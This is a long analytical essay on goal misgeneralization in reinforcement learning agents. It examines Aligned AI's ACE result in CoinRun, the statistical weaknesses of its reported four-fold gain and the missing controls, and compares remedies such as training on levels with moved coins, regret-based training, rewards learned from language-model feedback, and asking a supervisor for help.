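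### One choice and more training

A person chose between the two reward functions by looking at two images, one that scored highly under each, and deciding which showed the high-reward situation. This answer carries one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options.

Aligned AI had explained in its HappyFaces post that such an answer could be more useful than an ordinary label, because a label applies to one image while a choice between two classifiers applies to every image they process. The advantage depends on having good candidates. A reward function that rewarded the character for merely being near a coin might also supply a picture of the character touching one. The person would choose that picture and couldn't tell from it that the reward function was wrong.

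The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on random-coin levels, with the chosen reward function replacing the game's own reward. That is only about 0.05% of the 200 million steps that Langosco and colleagues used, and at least 100 episodes, since each episode was limited to 1,000 steps. The agent had therefore practised on random-coin levels before the test.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 other random-coin levels:

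| Agent | Goal or rule | Human choice | Coins collected | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | Alternates randomly between moving right and jumping right | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | Reward from fixed-coin levels | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| "Prudent" agent | Average of the two learned rewards | None | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | Learned reward for the coin | One | 71.70% | 16.20 |

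The baseline agent gets all its coins by accident. The prudent agent beat the baseline's score by about 2.7 times as much as the standard agent did, and the ACE agent beat it by about 4.5 times as much.

### What a prudent agent should do

The prudent agent is meant for situations where nobody has yet chosen between the two goals. Instead of guessing, it tries to satisfy both by maximizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'.$$

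In CoinRun, the order matters because getting the coin ends the episode. An agent that goes straight to a coin in mid-level can never collect the reward for reaching the end. Suppose the coin is 30 steps away, the end is 60 steps away, and returning from the end to the coin takes another 30. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.999, the two plans are worth

$$\text{coin first: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.999^{30}) \approx 0.49$$

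$$\text{end first: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.999^{60} + 0.999^{90}) \approx 0.93.$$

With exact versions of $R$ and $R'$, the best plan is usually to run past the coin, touch the wall and come back to the coin. An agent that did this reliably would collect nearly every coin it could return to, without being told that the coin was the intended goal.

The prudent agent collected 65.42% of the coins, so it evidently did not do this reliably. It may have needed more training, but the learned rewards could also be part of the reason. $R'$ gives a reward only the first time the character reaches the end. Two frames do not show whether the character has been there before, so a reward function based only on two frames might reward the agent again each time the character steps away from the wall and returns. Unless the researchers prevented this, the agent could get more reward by staying near the wall than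 by going back for the coin and ending the episode. The chosen coin reward does not have this problem, since the character can get the coin only once.

### Two filmed episodes

Armstrong and colleagues also filmed the standard agent and the ACE agent on the same levels. In one short level, both agents jump over the coin and land to the right of it. The ACE agent jumps back and gets the coin, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall.

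In another level, the coin lies on an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin. The standard agent stays on the left, and Armstrong says it is too "afraid" of the monsters to advance. The monsters are in the way of reaching the end, but an agent pursuing only the coin can finish the level without passing them.

The first episode is better evidence of coin-seeking, because a policy that only moves right would not turn back after passing the coin, however well it avoided hazards. In the second, the coin is on the way to the end, so a bolder right-moving agent might also have collected it. Running the ACE agent again with the coin elsewhere in that level would help tell whether it was seeking the coin. Neither film can show how often the agent behaves this way across the 50,000 test levels.

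### No published code or replication

Armstrong and colleagues called the algorithm proprietary, so other researchers cannot examine how it turned the unlabelled steps into two useful reward functions, which was the most important part of the method. When Aligned AI announced the result, it promised to make the algorithm and some demonstrations available for testing soon. Since then, nobody appears to have released code for the CoinRun experiment or published a replication.

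The 2023 algorithm might have worked similarly to the loss that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025, but their paper cannot confirm this. It does not cite the 2023 paper, although Armstrong worked on both.

Other groups have continued to work on the same problem with different methods. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained agents on fixed-coin levels and let them ask a supervisor for help on random-coin levels. They did not test ACE. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reviewed recent work on reducing goal misgeneralization in 2025. They discussed this approach and one that gives agents written task descriptions, but did not discuss ACE.

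Results from Trinh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on fixed-coin levels does not represent the coin at all in its internal state. If so, a reward function built on such an agent's internal features would be unlikely to recognize when the character gets the coin. ACE would have had to learn what a coin looks like from the images themselves, and it would be useful to know how it did so with so few unlabelled examples.

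### Who chose the coin?

The title of the 2023 paper describes the work as "solving" goal misgeneralization, and its abstract states that the agent uses "no new reward information in the new environment". In the text, however, Armstrong and colleagues describe the human choice that selected the coin reward. Public accounts of the experiment differ on the same point:

| Account | Information used after the coin moved | Who settled on the coin |
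|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract | No new reward information | Not stated |
| Paper's text | Unlabelled levels and one bit of human feedback | A person |
| Company press release | No new reward information | The AI |
| *Fortune* article | 50 examples with the coin in different places | The AI, by testing two hypotheses |

The abstract is accurate if "reward information" means rewards from the game, because the random-coin levels supplied none. The prudent agent used no human feedback either. But the ACE agent's score of 71.70% depended on a person judging which of two situations deserved a high reward. That judgment is reward information about the new levels in any ordinary sense, though very little.

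Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, does not mention the human choice and describes ACE as working out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would". This is hard to reconcile with the company's HappyFaces test. A designer might want a classifier for expressions or one for text, and Aligned AI had warned that an algorithm that assumed either one could be wrong. Similarly, a person who had played only levels with the coin in a fixed place might choose the coin because coins are valuable in most games, but they would be guessing.

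In the fuller account Kahn (2023) gave in *Fortune*, ACE forms the two hypotheses, tests which better accounts for the new data, and repeats the process until it finds an objective that fits. But the new data had no rewards, and an unlabelled picture of a coin in mid-level cannot show that getting the coin is the right goal. An algorithm could still favour one hypothesis by some other rule. Aligned AI mentioned having methods that choose a reward without human feedback, but the experiment described in the paper used a person to make the choice.

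Kahn also describes the 55.50% baseline as an agent performing random actions, but the agent always went right and chose randomly only whether to move or jump. An agent choosing randomly among all the controls would probably have collected far fewer coins.

### Hopes for wider use

Gorman, the chief executive of Aligned AI, told Kahn that ACE could help robots handle cups of different shapes and sizes without retraining, and that it could help moderate online content. In the press release, she mentioned cars driving from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never encountered, and called the benchmark "the linchpin" for making such things possible.

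Armstrong told Kahn that ACE had needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, though he saw good progress with half as many. The company still wanted to improve it so that it would find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Kahn compares this with a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit a woman crossing a road away from a crosswalk. By his account, the car's software had learned to detect crosswalks instead of pedestrians. A method that needs dozens of examples and more training would not have helped in time unless the developers had already collected or simulated those examples.

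Armstrong also expected ACE to make AI systems easier to interpret, because developers could see which objectives a system was considering. The two images in the CoinRun experiment are a simple example. He suggested that a language model might one day describe the objectives in words, which could help when a single image fits several objectives.

When Armstrong announced the result, he called it progress on goal generalization and thought it plausible that similar methods would extend to more dangerous environments. He expected that, even in smaller tasks, agents would also have to balance short-term against long-term generalization and avoid removing the part of themselves that extends their goals to new situations. CoinRun tests neither ability, because its levels are short and the character cannot change the program that controls it.

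## Do the test scores show that the ambiguity was resolved?

Armstrong and colleagues define an agent as having misgeneralized its goal if it behaves like a maximizer of $R'$ on both the training and the test levels, while a maximizer of $R$ would behave differently on the test levels. By the same standard, an agent solves the problem if it behaves like a maximizer of $R$ on random-coin levels, which would mean getting nearly every coin it could safely reach. The ACE agent got 71.70% of the coins. It could have been an imperfect coin-seeker, or a right-mover that had become better at picking up coins on its way.

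### Where "four-fold" comes from

The 2023 paper calls the result a "more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This does not mean four times as many coins. It compares how far each agent beat the right-moving baseline, which got 55.50%:

$$\frac{71.70 - 55.50}{59.13 - 55.50} = \frac{16.20}{3.63} \approx 4.5$$

The standard agent failed to get the coin in 40.87% of levels and the ACE agent in 28.30%, a difference of 12.57 percentage points. The ACE agent got about 21% more coins and failed about 31% less often.

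The four-fold figure is fragile because its denominator is so small. With no change in either agent's behavior, the improvement would have been twelve-fold if the baseline had scored 58% and 2.4-fold if it had scored 50%. The 12.57-point difference is a better summary because it does not depend on the baseline.

Luck in the choice of test levels cannot explain a gap of that size. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the ACE agent's score is

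$$\sqrt{\frac{0.717 \times 0.283}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two agents is about 0.3 points, so the gap is more than 40 times its sampling error.

But this calculation applies only to the networks the researchers tested. Another training run with a different random seed might give a different score, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between seeds. Suppose scores typically varied by 5 points between runs (an invented figure). The difference between one run of each method would then vary by about 7 points, so a gap of 12.57 points would be only suggestive. With five runs of each method, the average difference would vary by only about 3 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

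*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends doing at least five independent runs on MiniHack, another suite of reinforcement learning tasks, and reporting the median so that one unusual run doesn't distort the result. The standard agent's failure is probably stable, because Shah and colleagues reproduced it in their own experiment. The ACE agent's score also depends on which two reward functions the algorithm happened to learn, and nobody has published how much those functions vary between runs.

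### Accidental coins and accidental misses

An episode on a random-coin level can end with the character getting the coin, reaching the end without it, or dying or getting stuck before it does either. Koch and colleagues counted the last two outcomes separately, as failures of objective and failures of capability. Armstrong and colleagues published only the share of coins collected, which leaves more than one explanation for the ACE agent's gain. The following figures are invented, apart from the rounded coin scores:

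| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| ACE agent, if it learned to seek coins | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| ACE agent, if it only learned to survive | 72% | 26% | 2% |

In the last row, the agent gets more coins because it crosses more levels, and it picks up accidental coins at the same rate as before on the levels it crosses. This explanation has a limit. If $d$ is the share of levels on which the standard agent died or got stuck, perfect survival would raise its score to about

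$$\frac{59.13\%}{1-d},$$

which reaches 71.70% only if $d$ is at least 17.5%. If the standard agent died or got stuck less often than that, better survival could not account for the whole gain. A count of its deaths would therefore have been very informative, and anyone with recordings of the test episodes could make one.

A missed coin is also ambiguous, because an agent that heads for the coin and falls into a chasm gets the same score as one that ignores the coin. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr and Langosco, noticed that capability failures became more common when some training levels had randomly placed coins. He guessed that the agents had learned to do something more complicated than going right but were not yet competent at it. The same may have happened to the ACE agent, in which case its score understates how often it went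 for the coin.

The average also mixes levels that distinguish the two goals with levels that don't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with classifiers in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on shifted data, but they found that this pattern often comes from averaging over different kinds of shifted examples, and that it breaks down on coherent subsets of them. The pattern can therefore make misleading cues seem to be a rarer problem than they are.

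In CoinRun, the most important levels are those where an agent would miss the coin by only moving right. If both agents played the same 50,000 levels, the ACE agent must have succeeded on at least 31% of the levels where the standard agent failed. It could have succeeded on many more of them if it also failed on some levels that the standard agent solved. We could learn much more from separate scores for levels where the coin is off the usual route than from the overall average.

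Even on those levels, an agent might do better by learning where coins tend to be. Trinh and colleagues trained a controller on random-coin levels to choose, at each step, whether a fixed-coin agent or a coin-seeking expert should act. One version received only the fixed-coin agent's internal features, which seem to contain no information about the coin. It chose the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% of the time when it was absent. It had learned to switch to the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were, and it scored higher than the expert playing alone. A controller trained on random-coin levels can therefore exploit patterns in coin placement without detecting the coin. This does not show that a policy could reach 72% by searching ledges, because the expert still did the coin-seeking.

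### A right-mover or an agent that cannot see the coin

The right-moving baseline cannot respond to hazards or to the coin, so an agent may beat it by responding to either. Langosco and colleagues used a baseline policy that treats the coin as invisible but can still respond to hazards.

Let $A$ be an agent's score, $A_{\text{inv}}$ the score of the same agent when it cannot see the coin, and $B$ the right-moving baseline's score. Then

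$$A - B = (A - A_{\text{inv}}) + (A_{\text{inv}} - B).$$

The first bracket is the gain from seeing the coin, and the second is the gain from crossing levels more skilfully. For the standard agent, the total is 3.63 points, and Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that all of this comes from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. For the ACE agent, the total is 16.20 points, but they did not report $A_{\text{inv}}$. Nearly 13 of those points would come from seeing the coin if $A_{\text{inv}}$ were 59%, but fewer than 4 would if it were 68%.

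The two groups' published scores cannot fill this gap. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the earlier one. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the paper had used a different baseline, but said that Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method was reasonable.

The invisible-coin test also has a flaw. A coin-seeking agent might never have trained on a level that appears to have no coin, so it could behave strangely there. Some of the drop in its score would then come from the unfamiliar level rather than from the loss of its target. Moving a visible coin avoids this problem, so it is best to use both tests.

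### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues gave a formal definition that can be used to identify goal-directed behaviour by comparing $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They adapted the method from *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which holds that every physical system can be described both as an agent that pursues a goal and as a device that responds mechanically to its inputs.

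They applied it to paths through a 20×20 grid, with four possible moves at each step:

1. For the agent description, the calculation considers every accessible square as a possible goal, along with the true goal. The agent takes the best move towards its goal, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it moves at random. Averaging over all the goals and all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 gives $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of the path $\tau$.
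2. For the device description, it considers every possible table of fixed responses. A device's response depends only on its last move and on whether it faces an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal. Averaging over all the tables, again with random errors, gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.
3. If both descriptions are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the path comes from an agent is

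$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

The researchers tried this on four types of path. In the table, a lower value of $-\log p$ means that the description fits better:

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
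| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old place, the two logarithms differ by 15.9, which makes the agent description about 8 million times as likely as the device description. For the wandering path, the device description fits slightly better. The method separates a competent failure from an incompetent one. But the paths to the old and new places both get a probability of 0.9999, so a high probability shows only that the agent is pursuing some goal. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore also requires a low reward.

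The evidence for the method is limited because the researchers generated these paths by rule, not with a trained network. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and his colleagues had also tested their version only in small gridworlds. Besides the computing cost, Langosco and colleagues mention the difficulty of choosing a sensible range of goals and deciding in advance how likely each one is.

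The calculation might classify the standard CoinRun agent as a device, because "go right, and jump when something is in the way" is close to a table of fixed responses. The agent's habit of walking on through a permeable wall makes this plausible. If it were classified as a device, it would not count as misgeneralizing its goal under the formal definition, even though it is the field's best-known example of goal misgeneralization.

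For the ACE agent, it would be more useful to compare two goals than to compare agents with devices:

$$\frac{p(\tau \mid R)}{p(\tau \mid R')}$$

A step that serves both goals equally well contributes a factor of 1. Suppose a game has four actions and the agent acts at random 20% of the time. It then takes the best action for its goal with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. If the character has passed the coin and steps back towards it, the step is $0.85/0.05 = 17$ times as likely under $R$ as under $R'$. Three such steps make the whole path 4,913 times as likely under $R$.

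So a few steps back to the left are strong evidence of coin-seeking, while collecting coins on the way to the right-hand end may be no evidence of it, even if the agent collects a thousand. This makes the film of the ACE agent turning back informative, although it is short. However, the researchers chose which episodes to show, and the ratio compares only seeking coins with going right. A policy that goes right unless a coin is close, like the conditional behaviour Mini and colleagues found in mazes, would fit the film just as well.

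### New levels, new kinds of level and unknown shifts

Researchers call test data "held-out" when they keep it out of training, but this can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the agent has never seen those particular levels. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), for example, trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested each on 500 new levels, which had different seeds but came from the same generator with the same rules.

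A stricter meaning is that training contained no levels of that kind. Langosco and colleagues' tests mostly met this stricter meaning, since the agents had trained only on levels with the coin in a fixed place.

A test is stricter still if the designers don't know, when they build the method, what will change. This is hard to arrange with a public test like CoinRun, but it can happen by accident. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post pointed out that the network in one of their analyses had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the random-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares in the top left corner. The network therefore faced a second shift that the researchers had not intended.

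| Agent | New levels | New kind of level | Shift unknown to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging weights signals* | Yes | No | No shift |
| Langosco and colleagues, fixed-coin agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues, standard agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues, ACE agent | Yes | No | No |

The 2023 comparison is between the agents in the last two rows. Before the test, the ACE agent had explored 50 random-coin levels and trained for 100,000 steps on levels of the same kind, while the standard agent had never encountered a random-coin level. The 12.57-point gap therefore combines the effects of the learned reward and this experience.

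Using unlabelled data from the test conditions is acceptable. Lee and colleagues do the same with images, and describe their setting as close to transductive learning, in which a method receives the test inputs without the answers. A deployed robot could often collect such data too. Trinh and colleagues call access to the test distribution unrealistic for most applications, but they were discussing controllers trained there with the true reward, which ACE did not need. The only problem is the comparison. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* says researchers should make any additional information clear when they compare methods. Armstrong and colleagues describe the exploration and further training, but they include no agent that had the same experience without the chosen reward.

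### Which controls would decide the matter?

The most useful control would repeat the last stage of the ACE agent's training, 100,000 steps on random-coin levels, but use the learned version of the rejected reward, $R'$. If this control agent scored about 59%, the choice of reward would explain the ACE agent's gain. If it scored about 70%, experience of the levels would explain most of the gain.

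Another agent should be trained with the game's true reward for the same 100,000 steps, to show how much improvement was possible. If that agent reached 75%, ACE would have achieved 79% of the available gain without any reward from the new levels, which would be impressive. If it reached 95%, ACE would have achieved 35%. Some of the test mazes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study were impossible to solve, so they estimated the achievable score with agents trained entirely on levels that distinguish the goals. Such an agent's score is not a strict upper limit, because Trinh and colleagues' controllers outscored an expert that had trained on random-coin levels.

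All the agents should also receive the same inputs. ACE used pairs of successive frames because a single frame doesn't show how the character is moving. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents one frame at a time, and Armstrong and colleagues followed that set-up for the standard agent. If the ACE agent's policy, and not just its reward function, received both frames, the agent may simply have timed its jumps better.

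Each of these agents would need several seeds and separate counts of deaths and misses. Moving only the coin within a fixed level would also help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with the cheese in a maze, testing 122 versions with the same walls and starting point, then mapping the cheese positions where the agent succeeded. In CoinRun, a coin-seeker should succeed with the coin almost anywhere, while a right-mover should succeed only when the coin is along its usual route.

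Finally, the agents should be tested on a change that ACE had no chance to explore. The coin could be a different colour or size, or the level could end on the left. ACE learned its coin reward from pictures of ordinary coins, so tests with ordinary coins cannot show whether it recognizes a coin or just a small yellow patch. The designers would have to decide in advance whether a blue coin counts as a coin, because the original reward doesn't specify that either.

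### The evidence in ACE's favour

Despite these gaps, coin-seeking is still the most likely explanation for much of the improvement. The game gave the ACE agent no reward after the coin moved, so the agent could learn there only from the reward function it had inferred. A poor reward function would probably have made it worse. Better survival seems less likely, since the agent had already met the same hazards during its original training, which had far more steps than the extra training. Still, a little experience could have fixed a simple problem, such as getting stuck when the coin appears in an unfamiliar place.

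The prudent agent also improved, to 65.42%, although nobody had told it which reward was right. So the learned coin reward was already useful before a person chose it. But this score is almost exactly halfway between those of the standard agent and the ACE agent:

$$\frac{59.13 + 71.70}{2} = 65.415$$

If an agent trained further on the rejected reward scored the same as the standard agent, a designer who picked one of the two rewards at random, with equal probability, would get an agent that collects 65.4% of the coins on average, the same as the prudent agent. The match is probably a coincidence, but on this assumption, averaging the rewards had no visible advantage over choosing one at random, except that it avoids the risk of the worse result.

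The scores and the turning-back episode together are fairly good evidence that the ACE agent sometimes went out of its way for the coin.

### What does one human answer add?

Two designers could have the same fixed-coin levels, rewards and unlabelled pictures, but one wants the agent to get the coin and the other wants it to reach the end. An algorithm that uses only those data will treat both designers the same way, so it cannot reliably give each the agent they want. One answer from each designer is enough to fix this if both reward functions are in the set. The human choice in the 2023 experiment therefore supplied the one fact about the designers' intentions that the data did not contain. It added 6.28 points compared with the prudent agent's score.

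Choosing stays cheap as the number of hypotheses grows. Each answer that splits the remaining hypotheses in half removes one bit of uncertainty, so choosing among $N$ equally likely hypotheses takes about $\log_2 N$ answers, or four for 16 hypotheses. Lee and colleagues prove a related result for random labels. To find the best of $N$ classifiers with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

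$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen examples, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best classifier and the second best. With two classifiers, a difference of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, this gives 36 labels. With 16 classifiers, it gives only 52. But if the difference between two classifiers is 0.1, it gives 877.

The size of that difference matters in CoinRun because $R$ and $R'$ agree on most frames. If they differed on 4% of frames, a person would have to look at 74 random frames for a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. Armstrong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both avoided this by choosing pictures that separate the hypotheses. On data where two cues fitted every training label, DivDis with four labels from the new conditions did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

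These savings depend on having the right hypothesis in the set. DivDis missed the correct classifier in Benoit and colleagues' two-dimensional task, so no number of labels could have selected it.

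## What do other remedies achieve, and what information do they need?

A designer who can reward the agent on a few levels where the coin isn't at the end doesn't need a set of hypotheses, because ordinary training can then distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. Other remedies learn which goal is intended from a language model, or from a supervisor who steps in while the agent is playing.

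### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When just 2% of training levels had random coins, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often in tests with randomly placed coins. Higher shares reduced this failure further.

Fixed-coin levels give no evidence against a policy that only goes right, but on random-coin levels that policy loses the reward whenever it misses the coin. Each agent played at least 200,000 episodes in 200 million steps, and when 2% of levels had random coins, about 4,000 or more of those episodes did too. If the policy missed the coin in 40% of them, it would cross the level and earn nothing in about 1,600 episodes where turning back would have earned a reward of 10.

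The cost comparison from the first section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of levels have random coins, and each of these costs the hypothesis "go to the end" an average penalty of $\delta$ bits more than "get the coin". The coin hypothesis then has the lower total cost once the number of levels $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{coin}} - L_{\text{end}}}{\alpha\,\delta}.$$

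If the coin hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe and $\delta$ is 0.5 (both figures are invented), a share of 2% requires more than 10,000 levels, a share of 0.01% requires more than 2 million, and no number of levels is enough if the share is zero.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a shorter distance but in more levels. They placed it at random in the rightmost 20% of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and trained agents with ten seeds. These agents still got the coin when it could be anywhere in the level.

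This is more surprising than the 2% result, because the agents had never trained with a coin in the first four-fifths of a level. The goal "go right, then look for the coin in the last fifth" would also have fitted all their training levels, so the network and training algorithm must have favoured the simpler goal of getting the coin. One possible reason is that the picture in CoinRun scrolls with the character, which makes it hard to tell how much of the level is left.

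The same approach was less effective in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues increased the size of the top-right region where the cheese was placed from 1 to 16, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. So spreading the reward over a fifth of the level does not necessarily work in other games.

Both groups already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation, although a general change to training sometimes supplies the right kind. In their grid game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like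 agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Training where the regret is highest

The 2% figure applies only to CoinRun, and other environments can need a larger share of informative levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built Cheese in the Corner, a small maze game in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents still went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese, about 1% was enough.

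Their first theorem explains why rare levels can fail. It assumes that training is imperfect and may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This also limits how far the comparison above applies, since it implies that more training should eventually correct the goal. In Cheese on a Dish, substantially longer training helped only slightly.

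Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. Here is an invented example with two levels, where the best possible return is 1 on both:

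| Policy | Return, cheese in corner (99% of training) | Return, cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| Seeks the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.02 |

The corner policy has a higher average return, but the cheese-seeker has a much lower worst-case regret, which doesn't depend on how rare the second level is. Training for low worst-case regret uses a second program, called the adversary, to choose levels where the agent's regret is high. The adversary keeps choosing the second level as long as the agent ignores the cheese, because ignoring it gives a regret of 0 on the first level and 1 on the second.

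Comparing policies by worst return instead of worst regret would not work as well. Suppose a third level has the cheese walled in. Every policy gets 0 there, so all policies have the same worst return, and the cheese-seeker ranks no higher than the others. The best possible return on that level is also 0, so every policy has 0 regret there and the adversary has no reason to choose it.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum will get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any later mix of levels $\Lambda$:

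$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

When policies can observe the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the reward must be correct on all of them. If the adversary could choose only fixed-coin levels, a policy that moves right perfectly would have zero regret.

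Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that approximate this ideal. The first samples levels from the training mix and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned to pursue the cheese when only 1% of levels placed it outside the corner, and some learned to with an even smaller share of such levels. In Cheese on a Dish, regret-based training also succeeded at shares where ordinary training failed. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

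Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. Without such a solver, one can estimate the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This estimate failed in their version of Keys and Chests, where the informative levels had ten keys and three chests. If an agent consistently opens only one chest on such a level, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more, so the adversary does not select the level. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

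The methods also failed when informative levels were too rare to find. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, introduced a regret estimate that identifies difficult levels better than earlier estimates do, and its advantage grows with environment size. They aimed to improve general performance on new levels, so it is unknown whether their estimate would fix the failure in Keys and Chests.

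### A language model's judgement as reward

Regret-based training needs a correct reward wherever the goals differ. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, considered a designer who doesn't have one. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that is now several generations old, to judge an agent in the Maze game:

1. The agent trained for 50 million steps with the cheese in a top-right region, using the game's own reward.
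2. GPT-4 received 300 of the agent's attempts, written out as text, and a request to predict how its goal might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.
3. The researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. They formed 1,800 pairs from these, and GPT-4 chose the better attempt in each pair. It tended to prefer whichever came second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
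4. They trained a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ to predict the choices, then used it in place of the game's reward for the last 25 million steps, back in the original training mazes.

The reward function gives each attempt $\omega$ a total score $S(\omega)$, the sum of $\mathcal{R}$ over its steps. The predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first attempt is

$$P(\omega_1 \succ \omega_2) = \frac{e^{S(\omega_1)}}{e^{S(\omega_1)} + e^{S(\omega_2)}}.$$

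If the totals are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. Training adjusts $\mathcal{R}$ until the probabilities match the choices, so attempts that GPT-4 picks get higher rewards.

The agent with the learned reward did better than the standard agent in the random-cheese tests for seven of the ten training region sizes, and matched it for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. We would expect no gain at size 1 from the argument about $R$ and $R'$, because the last stage of training took place in mazes where going to the corner and getting the cheese were the same thing. The ACE agent, by contrast, trained with its learned reward on levels where the two goals differed.

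GPT-4 was also told the intended goal. A person wrote a sentence in the prompt saying that the mouse should get to the cheese and that this goal should generalize, and GPT-4 applied it to 1,800 comparisons. In a test on 100 attempts, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the mouse had reached it 77% of the time. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so a judge can be useful in a task it performs badly, although 77% is not very accurate when guessing would give 50%.

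### Asking for help during play

An agent could also leave the ambiguity unresolved in training and ask a supervisor for help when it reaches an unfamiliar level. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, with the coin-seeking expert from the previous section as the supervisor. Because the value of a supervisor's time varies from case to case, they compared methods at the same rate of asking for help, over 1,000 levels.

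They first had the agent ask when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when no action had a high probability. All five measures of uncertainty improved its score, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin mid-level. A policy that has learned to go right can be certain about its next action as it passes the coin, because its uncertainty is about how to go right, not whether going right is the goal.

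They then tried an anomaly detector, which asks for help when an observation differs from those in training. It did better with the agent's internal features than with the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Even so, asking at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the methods based on action probabilities. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the supervisor can steer the agent towards the coin before it has run past. The improvement over no help is therefore weak evidence that the agent recognized when it needed help.

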